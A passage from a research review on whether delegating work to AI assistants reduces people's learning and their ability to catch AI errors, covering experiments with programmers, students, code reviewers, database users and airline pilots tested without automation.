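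The table cannot support that conclusion, because people chose their own pattern of AI use. Someone who already half understands how programs do several things at once can ask a good conceptual question and will also do well on the quiz, while someone who is lost will keep asking the AI to fix things. This would explain why the people who debugged through the AI were the slowest and scored lowest, even if their way of using it did them no harm. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. To show cause, an experiment would have to assign people to a way of using the AI. Anthropic says the analysis draws no causal link. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of practice records, also treats the contrast between patterns as descriptive, though it treats the average effect as causal.

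In the recordings, some people pasted the AI's code and others retyped it by hand. Those who retyped it took longer but did not score noticeably better. This comparison has the same weakness as the six patterns, but it does not support the idea that performing the steps mechanically maintains a skill.

### What programming students remember two days later

A quiz taken minutes after a task might miss learning that takes time to consolidate, or detect a difference between groups that soon disappears. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested participants twice. They recruited 59 computer science students at one Australian university, most in their first year, and analysed results from 55. The students had 30 minutes to solve three introductory C programming problems. One group had ChatGPT and the other had Google with its AI features disabled.

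The ChatGPT group produced better work, scoring 89% against the Google group's 69%. The students then answered ten open questions about what they had just done, without seeing their code, and markers graded the answers without knowing which group each student was in. The ChatGPT group scored 41% and the Google group 53%. On the same questions 48 hours later, they scored 39% and 52%. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had learned less to begin with, which points to never-skilling rather than deskilling.

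Immediately after submitting, 85% of the Google group could correctly recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users regarded 45% of the code as their own, compared with 81% in the Google group. A CAD user in the same position would approve a bracket design for production without knowing what its dimensions refer to.

The students were tested on recall, which is only part of skill, and did not have to find a fault or change a program. Some questions were about details of the submitted solutions, which favoured students who had written their own. The ChatGPT group also spent less time on the problems (16.4 minutes against 24.1), so the experiment cannot show whether they learned less because they thought less or because they stopped sooner. Bergh and Vassar chose not to adjust for this because saving time is part of what the tool does. An employer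 who gives staff an AI to speed up their work will get both effects. But if the shorter time is the main cause, learners could spend the time saved on more practice and might learn just as much.

### Two tutors for school mathematics

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest of these experiments, which compared two AI tutors built on GPT-4 in a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's news report *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Their four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes, a second used an open chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third used a guided tutor that gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions.

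*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a working paper on the same trial, reports that students did 48% better on practice problems with the open chatbot, and 127% better with the guided tutor, than students without AI. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Those who had used the guided tutor scored no lower, but their gains in practice did not carry over to the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students had used the open chatbot as a "crutch".

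A teacher who looked only at the practice scores would have ranked the textbook group last. A manager who judges trainees by the models they build with AI help could misjudge their skill in the same way.

The 17% fall in this trial is relative and equals about 0.19 standard deviations. Measured the same way, the 17-point loss among Shen and Tamkin's programmers was roughly four times as large. Bergh and Vassar's gap was also large, at 0.71 and then 0.77 standard deviations. The school trial's smaller effect may come from its tasks or its larger size, since small experiments that find a clear effect tend to overestimate it. It gives the more precise estimate, but it is further from engineering work.

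The comparison of the two tutors is the best evidence in this group that design matters, because the researchers decided which tutor each student used. The same underlying model can do different amounts of harm depending on how people set it up, but the comparison does not show exactly why. The guided tutor both withheld solutions and supplied hints from teachers, and either could have protected learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, points out that they randomise interfaces and types of feedback, not what goes on in the learner's head. A natural-language layer resembles the open chatbot more than the guided tutor, since its purpose is to carry out the request.

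### Puzzles and fractions

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the point penalty for asking for help. The 124 participants solved puzzles in which they put six objects in order using five logical clues. They worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help available, then alone again. The simulated AI was a button that revealed the correct position of one object. Some participants had no button. Others lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points per use, and a solved puzzle earned one point.

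In the final round, the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.91). The group with cheap help was slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group with no help and 87 for the group with expensive help. All three groups improved in the number of objects placed correctly per minute. The group with cheap help improved least, but the evidence that it improved less than the group with no help was weak (p < 0.10, one-sided). This is at most modest support for never-skilling. The comparison is also limited because 33 of the 82 people who had the help button never pressed it.

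Wu and colleagues found a stronger pattern in how people behaved: those who spent more of the middle round thinking before they asked for help improved more. The number of requests they made did not predict improvement after accounting for initial ability. This fits the idea that learning depends on how much of the work people do themselves. But people chose how long to think, so the finding is a correlation, like the six patterns above. Wu and colleagues also used performance in the middle round to predict performance in the last. The prediction was too high for people who had used the button, because their assisted work overstated what they could do alone.

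*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments, with 1,222 people in all. In the first, adults recruited online worked on 12 fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar that already held each answer. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked without it.

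Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They noticed that the AI could help weak participants meet this threshold, so the AI group may have kept more of them. They repeated the experiment with 667 new people, using an unaided test at the start to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar that disappeared when the AI did, so that losing a sidebar could not explain the result. The effect persisted, but the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (71% against 77%), or 0.20 standard deviations, which is close to the effect in the Turkish school. Among these studies, this second experiment is the closest to a proper replication.

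Most of the participants in these experiments already knew how to work with fractions, and ten minutes of AI help is unlikely to have erased that. Some gave up. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the comparison group skipped 11%, which could account for about half the gap in correct answers. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was small enough to be chance. Participants' pay did not depend on getting the answers right. Part of the effect therefore looks more like disengagement than missing skill, and a low score on an unaided test can reflect either one if the people taking it have no reason to try.

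The second experiment also shows why comparisons between patterns of use can mislead. People who said they mainly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and people who asked for hints solved 76%. Those who had the AI but said they did not use it solved 89%, 12 points more than the comparison group, even though both groups worked without help and their scores on the opening test had not differed significantly. People who choose not to use an AI evidently differ from others in ways that a short test can miss, and the same is probably true of people who choose to ask it for explanations.

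### Experiments in which AI helped people learn

In contrast to the results above, Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students allowed to use AI scored higher on later tests. They gave 211 undergraduates at a US college up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary AI tools, and about two-thirds of those did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead. Both differences amount to 0.27 standard deviations.

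The first test had only five questions, and students in the AI group cheated on it more often. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the immediate gain. The second test is better evidence because it had ten new questions and students took it without AI or other resources. The AI group scored higher on that test too.

There is also a contrary result in programming, from an early study of novices learning Python by Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023). Bergh and Vassar report that AI help improved the novices' coding and made no significant difference to what they retained, either immediately or a week later. Contractor and Reyes put the one-week result at 0.41 standard deviations in favour of AI. The test asked people to modify existing code, which is closer to what a CAD user does with a colleague's model than recalling a line of code is.

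Differences in how long people worked may explain some of the disagreement. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI worked as long as the others, but spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. In Bergh and Vassar's, students with ChatGPT finished early. But in Shen and Tamkin's, the AI group learned less even though both groups took similar amounts of time.

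A more promising explanation is that the effect on learning depends on whether the AI takes over the work that teaches the tested skill. The undergraduates delegated some of the drafting of an essay, which left them more time to learn the gene editing material they were tested on. The programmers let the AI handle Trio errors they would otherwise have had to work through, and were then tested on debugging Trio code. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the part of a task that people delegate. If it is right, a CAD beginner who delegates only the commands could learn strategic knowledge faster than without AI.

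Contractor and Reyes also pooled results from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Losses came mostly from experiments in which the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains mostly from those in which it acted as a coach. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes an extreme case of coaching, a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations. These results show that learning with AI is not always worse. The average is weaker evidence about natural-language layers, because many of the pooled studies tested systems built or restricted for teaching.

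### Months of use, stronger agents and existing skills

The experiments show that never-skilling can happen within an hour, though it does not always happen. A person can produce correct work with AI and end up knowing less about it than someone who did it unaided. No independent team here repeated Shen and Tamkin's experiment with the same library and quiz, and the closest to a repeat is their own pilot. The evidence for an average loss comes from similar results on different tasks, and the loss was about 0.2 standard deviations in the largest studies.

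Such losses may or may not add up over months. A developer who learned less about Trio in the first hour might catch up in the second week, when a program fails and the AI can't fix it, or each small gap might make the next lesson harder to follow. Evidence from longer periods comes mostly from education. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' results on mathematics problems before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. On word problems, which chatbots handle easily, students appeared to do better when unsupervised but did worse when supervised without AI. This is consistent with a lasting loss, but no one assigned the students to use AI, and other things may have changed over the same years. Contractor and Reyes cite a similar result from a 2026 study by Strömberg and colleagues, in which AI raised homework scores and lowered exam scores, mostly among students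 who seemed to have outsourced their homework.

Other research gives no sign that the effect grows with time. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found that neither the length of the teaching period nor the version of the model significantly affected results. However, it compared only ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, so it is weak evidence about today's agents. Longer trials are feasible. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) randomly assigned programming students to different lessons on using AI, then gave them a paper test about six weeks later. But this trial compared ways of teaching students to prompt an AI, so it doesn't show how learning with AI compares with learning without it.

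Agents might make the losses larger. Shen and Tamkin regard their result as a lower bound, because people using a chat assistant at least have to think of questions, while an agent requires even less of them. GPT-4o could already write correct solutions to both Trio tasks, so a more capable model would not have changed what was available to participants, though it might have changed how many used those solutions. Of the 25 people in the AI group whose recordings survived, 21 asked the assistant to explain something, and only four delegated everything from the start. A CAD assistant that builds a part as soon as a designer describes it gives the designer fewer occasions to ask for explanations. A chat experiment cannot show whether users of such tools ask anyway.

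These experiments measure learning from a fixed amount of work, which by design excludes the possibility that agents could help learners by letting them do more work. Shen and Tamkin cut their study from five tasks to two, partly so that people with AI would not meet more concepts just by finishing more tasks. At work, finishing more tasks is the main reason to use AI. A junior designer who completes ten brackets with AI in the time it once took to complete two might learn more in total, even while learning less from each bracket.

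Finally, almost all of this evidence concerns skills that people were still learning. Shen and Tamkin's participants had programmed for years, but the quiz asked about Trio, which was new to all of them. We can't tell from their scores whether an engineer who has built parametric models by hand for a decade would lose that skill after a year of asking an AI to do it.

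## Experiments on understanding and checking work done by AI

Learning less about a tool weakens oversight only if people need the knowledge they failed to gain to catch the AI's errors. This is the third of the four steps, and Shen and Tamkin's result gives it some support, since their AI group fell furthest behind on debugging questions. But answering a quiz about a library is different from reviewing work an AI has just produced. Some researchers have studied that situation by asking people about a program an AI helped them write. Others put faults into a piece of work and count how many its reviewers find. Most of these experiments are about software, several are about databases, and a few are about other subjects, but none used CAD or PLM.

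### Understanding a game that an agent wrote

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave 54 computer science students up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a form of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols per turn. A randomly chosen half had an agent that edited their files directly and showed them each change. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write the program or adapt the snippets themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, a model from spring 2025. A natural-language layer in CAD works like the agent.

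The agent group finished sooner and met more of the game's requirements. The students then answered 12 unannounced questions about their own code. They could see only the code snippets shown in the questions.

| What the question asked | Agent group | Chatbot group | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
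| What is this piece of your code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

The four rows average about 67% for the agent group and 84% for the chatbot group. The overall gap was large, at more than 0.80 standard deviations (p < 0.002).

The third row is more worrying for oversight than the second. In the second, agent users barely recognised their own programs, since guessing would score 50%, but a reviewer can always open the file. In the third, the code was on the screen and agent users were still worse at saying what it did.

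The questions in the table's last row are the most similar to the example of typing 120 into the bracket's width field. One asked what would happen to the board if a loop skipped its last row. The groups did equally well on these questions. Balepur and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too easy, or that people who work with an agent still learn how their website behaves, even if they don't know the code. If the second explanation is right, the agent users kept an ability that reviewers badly need. Each student got only three such questions, so the result is weak evidence either way.

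The students then had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their own games. This time everyone had the limited chatbot. The agent group scored about 4 percentage points higher, which could easily be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 16 points lower to 24 higher). Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from more complete code raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, and that understanding that code less well lowered it by about 20. These two estimates are less certain than the overall difference, because they assume that nothing else, such as motivation, affected both understanding and success.

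The experiment compared two kinds of AI help. It had no group without AI because the researchers doubted that students would obey a ban. Students working without AI might have understood their code even better than the chatbot group, or less well if the chatbot's help with syntax taught them something. The agent was also weak by the standards of late 2026. One student complained that it would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions". A stronger agent would do this less often, but its users would have less reason to look at the code.

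### Prior skill, pasted prompts and accepted edits

Before the task, the students took a short quiz on web programming. In the chatbot group, students with higher scores built better games, while in the agent group, novices' games were as accurate as experts'. In both groups, students who knew more beforehand understood their code better. A teacher or manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which agent users understood their code.

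This supports the third step, because it suggests that ordinary programming skill helps people understand code they did not write. However, this is a correlation, and students with high quiz scores may also have been more careful or more interested. Prior skill also did not clearly help the agent users when they had to extend their games.

Balepur and colleagues also found that 25 of the 27 agent users pasted in the task's requirements at least once, and that such prompts made up 79% of the total. The nine students who sometimes translated a requirement into code terms, for instance by naming the page element they wanted, averaged 74% on the questions about their code, compared with 65% for those who pasted requirements. However, the two groups overlapped heavily, and their quiz scores were similar.

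Six students asked the agent to explain the project, and they averaged only 64%. In Shen and Tamkin's recordings, by contrast, people who asked for explanations did best. Perhaps the students asked for an explanation when they were already confused. Either way, a designer who asks the assistant to explain a model may still not understand it.

Students also differed in how they approved changes. Six sometimes sent the next prompt without reviewing the last edit, which accepted the edit automatically, and they averaged 62%. Seven approved changes one file at a time and averaged 78%, which was still below the chatbot group's average. These seven had scored higher on the opening quiz, but the pattern persisted when the researchers adjusted for that. The groups were very small, however, and the students chose their own habits. Autodesk's advice to confirm proposed steps before executing them resembles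 the file-by-file approach, and these results suggest it may help without replacing what people learn by doing the work.

### When someone else has to change the code

A larger experiment seems to point the other way. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. About half added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. The other 75 each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

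The developers given AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, while those given code written without AI took 173. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56). The final code's quality, scored by a program that looks for confusing structure, did not differ significantly either. Borg and colleagues found no consistent sign that AI had made the code harder to maintain.

The two findings can both be right, because Balepur and colleagues' experiment measured how well students understood their own programs, while Borg and colleagues' measured the code itself. In the second half of Borg and colleagues' experiment, every developer was new to the code, whether or not AI had helped write it. If the first developers understood their AI-assisted code poorly, that could not slow down the second ones, who never spoke to them. Balepur and colleagues' students had to extend their own programs,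 so their performance depended partly on what they had learned while making them.

At work, people need to be able to edit a model and to explain its design. A colleague who widens a bracket modeled by AI may find the model as easy to follow as one built by hand. But the designer who requested it may not be able to tell the colleague why the hole is 90 mm from the left edge.

Borg and colleagues' reassuring result also has limits. They planned for 128 people in the second phase but got 75, so they had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was large. Their confidence interval for the time needed to extend AI-assisted code ranges from 90 minutes quicker to 38 minutes slower. They collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. They also passed on only code that had met a set of acceptance tests, so the experiment provides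 little evidence about hidden errors. AI-assisted CAD models might fare worse than the Java code, because GPT-5.2 often wrote plain numbers into its OpenSCAD parts where it could have referred to other parameters.

### How many faults reviewers catch

Understanding code should help people find faults in it, but planting faults tests that ability directly. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) put 48 faults into 12 small programs and gave the programs to 29 developers to review. Most of the faults didn't produce wrong results but made the code harder to understand or change, as the bracket's fixed 90 does. Others were outright bugs, such as a converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal numbers, which are base 16.

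Without AI, the typical review caught half of the planted faults. Neither years of programming experience nor experience of code review significantly predicted whether a developer found a given fault. The figures in Tufano and colleagues' statistical model imply that ten more years of experience was associated with about 16% lower odds of finding it, with an uncertainty range from about 45% lower to 30% higher.

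This result is only limited evidence against the idea that oversight depends on expertise, because every participant had programmed for at least three years. The study therefore compared experienced programmers with very experienced ones. Years of experience are also a poor measure of skill, as Bhavnani and John's recording of a CAD user showed. Balepur and colleagues measured skill with a quiz, and the scores did predict understanding.

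In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, the researchers planted the faults and the AI only helped with the review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to an overseer's job by having 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes made an error that caused a check to fail, and sometimes made one that passed the checks. Participants readily noticed the faulty work when a check failed, but when none did, they often missed the error and remained highly confident.

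Some of them missed these silent errors because they ran only generic checks. Others never produced a result that would have exposed the fault, and some saw the evidence but misread it. A designer who measures the bracket's hole, finds the correct 10 mm and approves the part is doing a generic check. This designer lacks the strategic knowledge of which test would reveal the problem, and knowing more commands would not help.

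Confidence was a poor guide here, but Balepur and colleagues found that students' ratings of how well they understood their code matched their scores fairly closely. People may know that they don't understand a program and still be sure that it works.

A habit of asking the AI about problems can sometimes make up for not knowing what to look for. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), 14 people wrote software with AI assistants, and only two caught security flaws that nobody had pointed out to them. One saw that the program took a user's identity from the incoming request, so anybody could edit anybody else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were further security concerns and learned of a kind of attack they hadn't thought of. Unlike the first participant, the second didn't need expertise to find the problem, though judging the AI's answer could still take some knowledge. The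 flaws arose naturally in these sessions, so the total number is unknown and a detection rate can't be calculated.

Experts in other fields also miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts caught 44% of errors planted in an AI's ratings of teaching videos, and wrongly objected to 10% of its correct ratings. The rate of wrong objections matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. The experts caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. *DeepFact* (2026), which hid altered claims among those taken from AI-written research reports, describes checking by PhD-level specialists as unreliable. Neither study included novices, so neither shows how much expertise helped.

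*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) gives a better idea of what a human reviewer adds. A person worked with a team of AI agents through three laboratory experiments, and detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors introduced by the agents that the paper calls "cogs". The agents also caught errors, including their own, so these low figures don't necessarily mean the oversight was poor. The agents often found problems by reading code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. The person almost never fixed the errors.

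### Database queries written from plain language

Databases had natural-language interfaces before CAD did. The AI turns a question into SQL, the language used to query most databases. Its mistakes can resemble the fixed 90. Suppose a manager asks for the average number of orders per customer. If the AI's query matches customers to orders in the usual way, it leaves out customers who never ordered anything. The query still runs, but the average it returns is believable and too high.

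*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) describes an experiment in which nine novices, ten intermediate users and seven experienced users tried to repair database queries that AI models had got wrong. They correctly repaired 56% of the queries overall, including 73% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. They did better when the mistake was confined to one part of the query, such as a wrong value, than when it involved how the query combined several tables.

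For most queries, participants also had one of three aids: a step-by-step explanation of the query, a diagram or a chatbot. None of these significantly improved accuracy (p = 0.82). Novices and intermediate users consulted the explanation and the diagram for more than four-fifths of the queries where they were available, while experts did so for about half. One expert said that most errors were visible at first glance. The researchers broke down accuracy by difficulty and type of error but not by expertise, so their results don't show whether experts repaired more queries. Every query was wrong and participants knew they had to fix it, so the study measures diagnosis and repair but not the harder task of noticing that something is wrong. Current models would also make fewer of these mistakes.

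People who already know SQL seem to adjust their checking to the task. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) compared some who had an AI write their queries with others who wrote them by hand. The AI users tended to trust the first result and treat it as a draft to check. On easy tasks, they looked at the schema, which lists the database's tables and columns, less often than the people writing by hand, but on hard tasks they consulted it just as often. When something went wrong, they looked for a mismatch between their question and the query's logic, while the others struggled with syntax and with finding the right tables. Delegation spared the AI users much of the work of writing commands and left them with the strategic part, as vendors of CAD assistants promise, but these users had already learned SQL.

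Skill does not determine how much people delegate, either. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026), a study of 16 people, both beginners and advanced users ranged from delegating little of the debugging to delegating most of it. Some judged the AI's proposed repair without first working out their own.

### Automation bias

Judging the machine's answer first risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias can lead knowledgeable people to make obvious errors. They draw on incidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences.

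Tufano and colleagues saw signs of the second form. Their developers reviewed some programs unaided and others with a ready-made ChatGPT review, which listed 42% of the planted faults on average. The developers' final reviews listed a median of 50% of the planted faults in both cases. When they had the ChatGPT review, they kept 89% of its points, found barely any further planted faults, and saved no time.

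Part of this may be overlap, since ChatGPT could have listed the same faults the developers would have found on their own. But developers who had ChatGPT's review also looked in fewer places. Across all the programs, they commented on 371 different lines, mostly near the places it had marked, while those working unaided commented on 484. Most of the developers worked under more than one of these conditions, so a lack of skill can't explain the narrower search, which is closer to disengagement than to deskilling. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the human has submitted one.

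In a third condition, the developers received a review that listed every planted fault, and they usually kept all the faults on the list. Following an automated review is right when the review is correct, but the results of a developer who always follows it depend only on the quality of the review, however much the developer knows.

AI help of this kind may be worse for experienced people than for novices. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices solved clearly more debugging problems with an AI, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without one. This fits the idea that a plausible suggestion can lead a capable person away from a better answer, though the study did not test that explanation.

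Some reviewers are biased against AI. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four security flaws. They then told the participants that a person had written one repair and an AI the other, although AI models had written both. Most participants ignored the label, but some switched from their first choice to the supposedly human one, and a few admitted that the label was the reason.

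This kind of suspicion is not much use to an overseer, because someone who distrusts everything an AI makes still has to find the fixed 90 among the correct dimensions. Iannone and colleagues measured which repair people preferred, not whether they found an error, and both repairs had passed the relevant tests.

Other lapses in checking are deliberate. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, and several said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been right before. One called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. The worker in Huang and colleagues' model makes the same kind of choice. Other interviewees realised only afterwards that they had stopped checking, usually when something visibly failed.

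### From lost practice to missed errors

None of these experiments follows the same people over time to see whether they miss more errors after losing practice. To do that, researchers would have to count how many planted faults each person catches, have a random half delegate their work to an AI for some months, and then test everyone again on new faults of equal difficulty. No such study appears to exist for CAD, PLM or infrastructure software. Liu and colleagues took AI away from people and tested them again, but they counted the problems people solved, not the errors they caught in an AI's work.

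The nearest result comes from research on fake news. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), people judged news items with an AI's help and later without it. They believed less misinformation while the AI was helping, but afterwards they were worse than before at spotting fake items on their own. Their judgement of real items stayed about the same. The result is relevant because the same people got worse at detection. But the fakes were not mistakes in work the participants had delegated, and spotting a false headline has little in common with tracing a dimension.

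*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people in three waves as AI became a normal part of their work. The share who used it for regular tasks rose from 19% to 65%. The paper interprets changes in their confidence as an erosion of their ability to verify answers, but it did not test that ability. People might also become less confident because they have learned how often AI is wrong, and that knowledge would probably make them better overseers.

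The third step therefore has only partial support. People with more prior programming skill tended to understand an agent's code better, and those who missed silent errors often did not know what to test. Both findings suggest that losing strategic knowledge would harm oversight more than forgetting commands. Experienced reviewers also missed about half of the problems, so keeping engineers in practice would not be enough to catch everything. Most of these experiments lasted no more than a few hours, so they cannot show whether an engineer who has always thought to try another width would stop doing so after a year of delegating.

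## Tests of experienced pilots and lawyers without their tools

Most people in the experiments so far were learning something new, so their poor results without tools suggested never-skilling. To find deskilling, researchers have to test people who once had the skill. Airline pilots suit this test because they learn to fly and navigate by hand, then spend much of their careers supervising computers that do both. Lawyers who draft patents with AI have used it for much less time, but their work is more like a designer's.

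### Airline pilots flying by hand

For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, including 623 in the past year. They had spent 73% of their hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows a programmed route and tracks the aircraft's position along it. They had a flight director, which shows the pilot which control movements to make, for 89% of their hours.

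Each pilot flew for about five hours in two sessions, around an airport most of them did not know. The copilot worked for the researchers and carried out routine requests, but did not point out problems or suggest solutions, so the test measured what one pilot could do without a second person checking.

The researchers tested hand-eye skills by removing the automation in stages. Pilots flew with the autopilot, then by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle, and then by hand from the basic instruments. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude, more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, or far off course.

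Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with all these aids off. But when all 16 flew the arrival from basic instruments, they missed one of 48 course assignments, seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed none, four and one respectively, and the differences could have been due to chance. Casner and colleagues conclude that these skills were rusty but mostly intact.

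Partial automation could be harder to use than none. When pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments using the flight director and automatic throttle, but only 2 of 32 using basic instruments. Based on speed errors during the arrival, Casner and colleagues suspected that some pilots did not fully understand how the automatic throttle worked without the autopilot.

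### Navigating without the computer

The 16 pilots had more trouble when they lost the flight management computer and its map and had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had practised this thoroughly in their initial training, but none had kept practising it.

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune the radio to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
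| Set the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Find the point where a pilot who can't land must climb away | 7 of 16 |
| Stay above the lowest permitted altitude | 3 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the flight without significant navigation errors. Four failed to begin a descent that they had read on the chart and said aloud.

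Nearly all the pilots remembered how to work the radio equipment. They made serious errors when they failed to go back to the chart, work out where they were and decide what had to happen next. The computer had been keeping track of the flight for them. Casner told Inside Science that a pilot without automation has to keep a picture of the flight in mind: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

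The researchers also made three instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Identified the fault | Strayed off altitude or heading, or came close to a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

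The pilots noticed 47 of the 48 faults (98%), but they identified only 37 and often followed the faulty instrument anyway. The detection rate alone would have shown almost no problem. Correct altitude and heading readings were available elsewhere in the cockpit, but all five pilots who did not check the other altimeters strayed from their altitude. The airspeed fault was harder because no airspeed reading in the cockpit was reliable, and half the pilots set off the stall warning four or more times.

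Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised handling puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the faults no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

Casner and colleagues could not directly measure whether the pilots' skills had declined, because they had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had kept navigating by beacon. They inferred a decline from the pilots' training and lack of recent practice. That inference is reasonable for navigation, which every pilot had once done well enough to qualify. It is less certain for instrument failures, because three of the 16 did not recall much training in them, and some pilots may never have been good at handling them.

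### Thinking about something else

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, about the flight more generally, or about something unrelated. With the autopilot on, 20% of their thoughts were unrelated to the flight. This fell to 12% when they flew by hand with the flight director and to 7% when they flew from basic instruments.

Pilots who reported more unrelated thoughts made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Unrelated thoughts correlated more strongly with the number of stall warnings, at 0.76, but had no significant correlation with errors in hand flying.

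Casner and colleagues think that pilots keep their navigation skills if they follow what the computer is doing, but lose them if they let it work alone. If so, attentive supervision is a form of practice, and delegation need not weaken the overseer. Attentive overseers would then avoid the first of the four steps from delegation to missed errors.

The correlations only weakly support this hopeful conclusion. With 16 pilots, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval for the first correlation of about 0.1 to 0.8. The researchers measured thoughts and errors on the same day, so a pilot whose mind wandered in the simulator may have missed a turn through inattention rather than lost skill. To separate the effects of inattention and lost skill, researchers would have to assign some pilots to follow the automation closely for months and then test everyone. Casner and colleagues call for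 research on this, and doubt that people can keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

### How skills fade without practice

Psychologists have studied forgetting more directly by training people, stopping their practice and testing them later. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did this with instrument flying in 1971. As Casner and colleagues describe it, the trainees became proficient and then did not fly for four months. Their hand-eye skills held up well if they had learned them well, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations. Casner and colleagues conclude from this that cognitive skills need more frequent practice, however well people first learned them.

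Other tasks show a similar difference. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results from 53 articles and found that people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that required accuracy than on those that required speed. The average loss grew from about 0.1 standard deviations within a day of training to 1.4 after more than a year without practice, which would take an average performer down to about the 8th percentile of the group's original scores.

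These averages describe people who stopped using a skill altogether. Most engineers who delegate to AI would still open models, read configuration files and sometimes fix things themselves, so we can't use the averages to estimate how much skill they would lose in a year of working with it. Some skills also last much longer than average. Boet and colleagues (2011) concluded in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* that complex procedural skills lasted at least a year after a single session in a realistic simulator.

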